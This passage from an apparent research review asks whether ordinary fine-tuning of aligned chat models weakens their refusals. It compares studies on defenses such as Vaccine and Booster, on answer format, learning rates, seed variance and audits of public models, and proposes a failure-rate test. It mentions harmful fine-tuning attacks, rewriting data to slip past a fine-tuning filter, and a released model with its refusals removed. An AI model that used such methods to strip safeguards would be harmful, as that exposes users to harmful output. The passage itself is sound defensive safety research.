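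Their aligned models provide better evidence. The Vaccine model appears to have scored 43.8 before fine-tuning and scored 42.4 after training on clean SST2 data, so it did not get worse. But a model that already answers two in five harmful questions is a poor test of whether refusals last. The later Booster and Antibody experiments are more convincing, since models with ordinary alignment scored only 1.3 after clean SST2 training and 2.1 after clean GSM8K training. The SST2 score could still understate any damage if the model had learned to give one-word answers. That is less likely for GSM8K, whose answers are worked solutions.

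Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, similarly concluded that benign users are unlikely to produce harmful models by accident. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on each of seven datasets with definite right answers, such as GSM8K and multiple-choice questions. When they used the usual prompt for each dataset, the model still gave no harmful answers on one set of test prompts. On a second set, its rate of harmful answers fell below the original 19 percent.

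### What could explain the disagreement

The amount of training doesn't seem to be the main reason. Vaccine's SST2 run presents 20,000 examples over 20 epochs, while one epoch of Dolly presents about 15,000. The learning rates, 1e-5 and 2e-5, are also fairly close.

The form of the answers looks more important. Eiras and colleagues used the same Llama 2 chat model as Qi and colleagues, but replaced open-ended requests with tasks that mostly have short, fixed answers. They also tested the effect of form more directly on GPT-3.5, using PIQA, a set of common-sense questions about physical tasks. After training on PIQA in its usual format, the model gave harmful answers to 0.2 percent of test prompts. After training on a version that another language model had rewritten as instructions with full replies, it did so for 29.4 percent.

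Eiras and colleagues present the rewriting as something a malicious customer might do to get past a filter, but an honest developer could easily end up with data in the same form. The travel agency's exchanges are requests with complete, helpful replies, so they resemble Alpaca or the rewritten PIQA more than SST2. The recipe's AlpacaEval task is the closest match to the agency's data, but it has only 700 examples and is one of four tasks.

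Form can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that safety was damaged by fine-tuning on GSM8K and two other datasets that Eiras and colleagues had used. They attribute the earlier result to a well-aligned starting model and cautious learning rates. In their experiments, raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 2e-4 greatly increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. Mistral lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate.

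The higher rate also generally made the models more accurate at their tasks, unlike in the experiments behind the recipe's choice of 1e-5. A developer who follows the Thinking Machines guide will try several rates and keep the one that works best. On most of the tasks in *DataRx*, that developer would choose 2e-4 over 2e-5 and unintentionally get a less safe model.

Researchers have also proposed other causes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few outlying training examples, aggressive hyperparameters and the curvature of the loss, and proposes that benign training disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests to refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also mentions similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data. If outlying examples or this similarity matter, even a careful sweep of learning rates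 on SST2 would miss the problem because the data would stay the same.

The starting model also needs to vary, because developers typically download a chat model that its publisher has already aligned, not the research model that the recipe usually uses. TamperBench did attack released chat models and found some harm after fine-tuning on book text, but its search selected the most harmful settings rather than those a developer would prefer.

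### When a developer tries to prevent the damage

A careful developer can add safety examples to the training file or adopt one of the published fine-tuning-stage defenses. But adding safety examples can make a model less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added one randomly chosen example from BeaverTails for every 100 task examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.2 to 59.2 percent. The same amount of data from another safety collection, Aegis, reduced the rate to 7.5 percent.

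Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. The dataset contains both safe and unsafe answers, so the random selection may have included some unsafe ones. If so, the developer would have accidentally run a small version of the standard attack, with a harmful ratio below 1 percent. The sharp rise would then be a reason for caution about Vaccine's results at p = 0.01, which came from a lower learning rate.

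Some defenses also depend on settings that the developer might change. *AsFT* (2025) compares its own method with SafeInstr and BEA, which rely on added data, and finds that these two defenses work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, their harmful scores rise quickly. The *AsFT* team had an incentive to find this, but the result agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw when they varied the learning rate for other defenses.

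### Models that developers have already published

Researchers can also study the effects of ordinary fine-tuning by testing models that ordinary developers have made. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public models from Hugging Face, comparing each with the official chat model from the same family. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official model. Four models related to Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop in safety.

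The Llama average includes some models that aren't relevant to accidents. One is the original pre-trained model, which never had the official chat training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Another is a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. Among the others, two models trained to call software functions lost 1.1 and 5.7 points, and a coding model lost 3.1. Vikhr-Instruct, a general chat model, became 6.2 points safer.

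These changes are small compared with many of the laboratory results, and they reflect settings that real developers chose. But Han and Takahashi selected well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most. The sample is also too small to estimate how often a serious loss occurs. The audit is best read as evidence that accidental damage varies a lot between developers.

### Scores that change from run to run

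A developer usually trains a model once or a few times and keeps one version, so variation between runs matters as much as the average result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs, repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy after every epoch. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled.

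Fine-tuning substantially increased the harmful share in every case, but how much depended on details that papers often treat as trivial. After four epochs on Dolly, a Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the models choose words. When Fraser and colleagues gave the same model the same requests five times, the scores also varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral.

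A nine-point gap is nearly as large as the 9.8-point advantage over ordinary alignment that Vaccine reports in its introduction. A comparison based on one run of each model could therefore make a defense look better only because of a lucky seed. The size of the variation will differ for other models and tests.

Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but Han and Takahashi treat Llama-3.2-1B as the version from before instruction training. The rise in harmful answers may therefore come partly from a model learning to answer requests properly, as well as from lost refusals. This could also help explain why training Llama on its own answers did much less damage than training it on the answers in the datasets. Inconsistent measurement is a problem whichever description is correct.

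When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the process. Developers who download a model get no such safeguards, so a good result from a real hosted service may not reliably predict what will happen on their own computers.

### What would support the limited claim

To support a claim about ordinary developers, a test has to cover the choices they commonly make. Let H(w, c) again be the harmful score of a model with weights w after training under configuration c, and let H₀(w) be its score before training. If c now includes the task and the random seed, the claim could take this form:

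Pr [H(w, c) − H₀(w) > δ] ≤ α, for c drawn from the configurations developers commonly use

Here δ is the largest acceptable rise in the harmful score and α is the largest acceptable share of developers who exceed it. A limit on the average rise would be weaker, because the average can stay low even if a few developers end up with a dangerous model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a similar change in how developers train models, limiting the rate of safety regressions instead of the average safety loss.

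The test should start with the chat model the publisher intends to release, both with and without the defense. It should include tasks that require full conversational replies as well as tasks that require one-word labels. A reasonable sweep might cover learning rates from 1e-5 to 2e-4, one to five epochs, and both LoRA and full training. For each task, researchers could report the harmful score at the setting with the best accuracy, since a developer would probably keep that model. They should also repeat runs with different seeds and generate the test answers at the temperatures people use.

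A few successful runs aren't enough to show that failures are rare. If five independent runs all stay within the limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. About 60 runs without a failure would bring that bound down to 5 percent. Running that many is realistic for a small model, since Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model and fine-tuning attack in TamperBench.

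The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of what developers do, and nobody seems to have good figures on that. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models derived from four small base models and used a language model to check how well many of their public descriptions documented the task, method and data. Researchers could collect learning rates and numbers of epochs in the same way, though many descriptions probably leave them out. Until better figures exist, a publisher could state the range of settings tested alongside the download, so that a developer who needs a higher learning rate knows to check the model's refusals again before using it.
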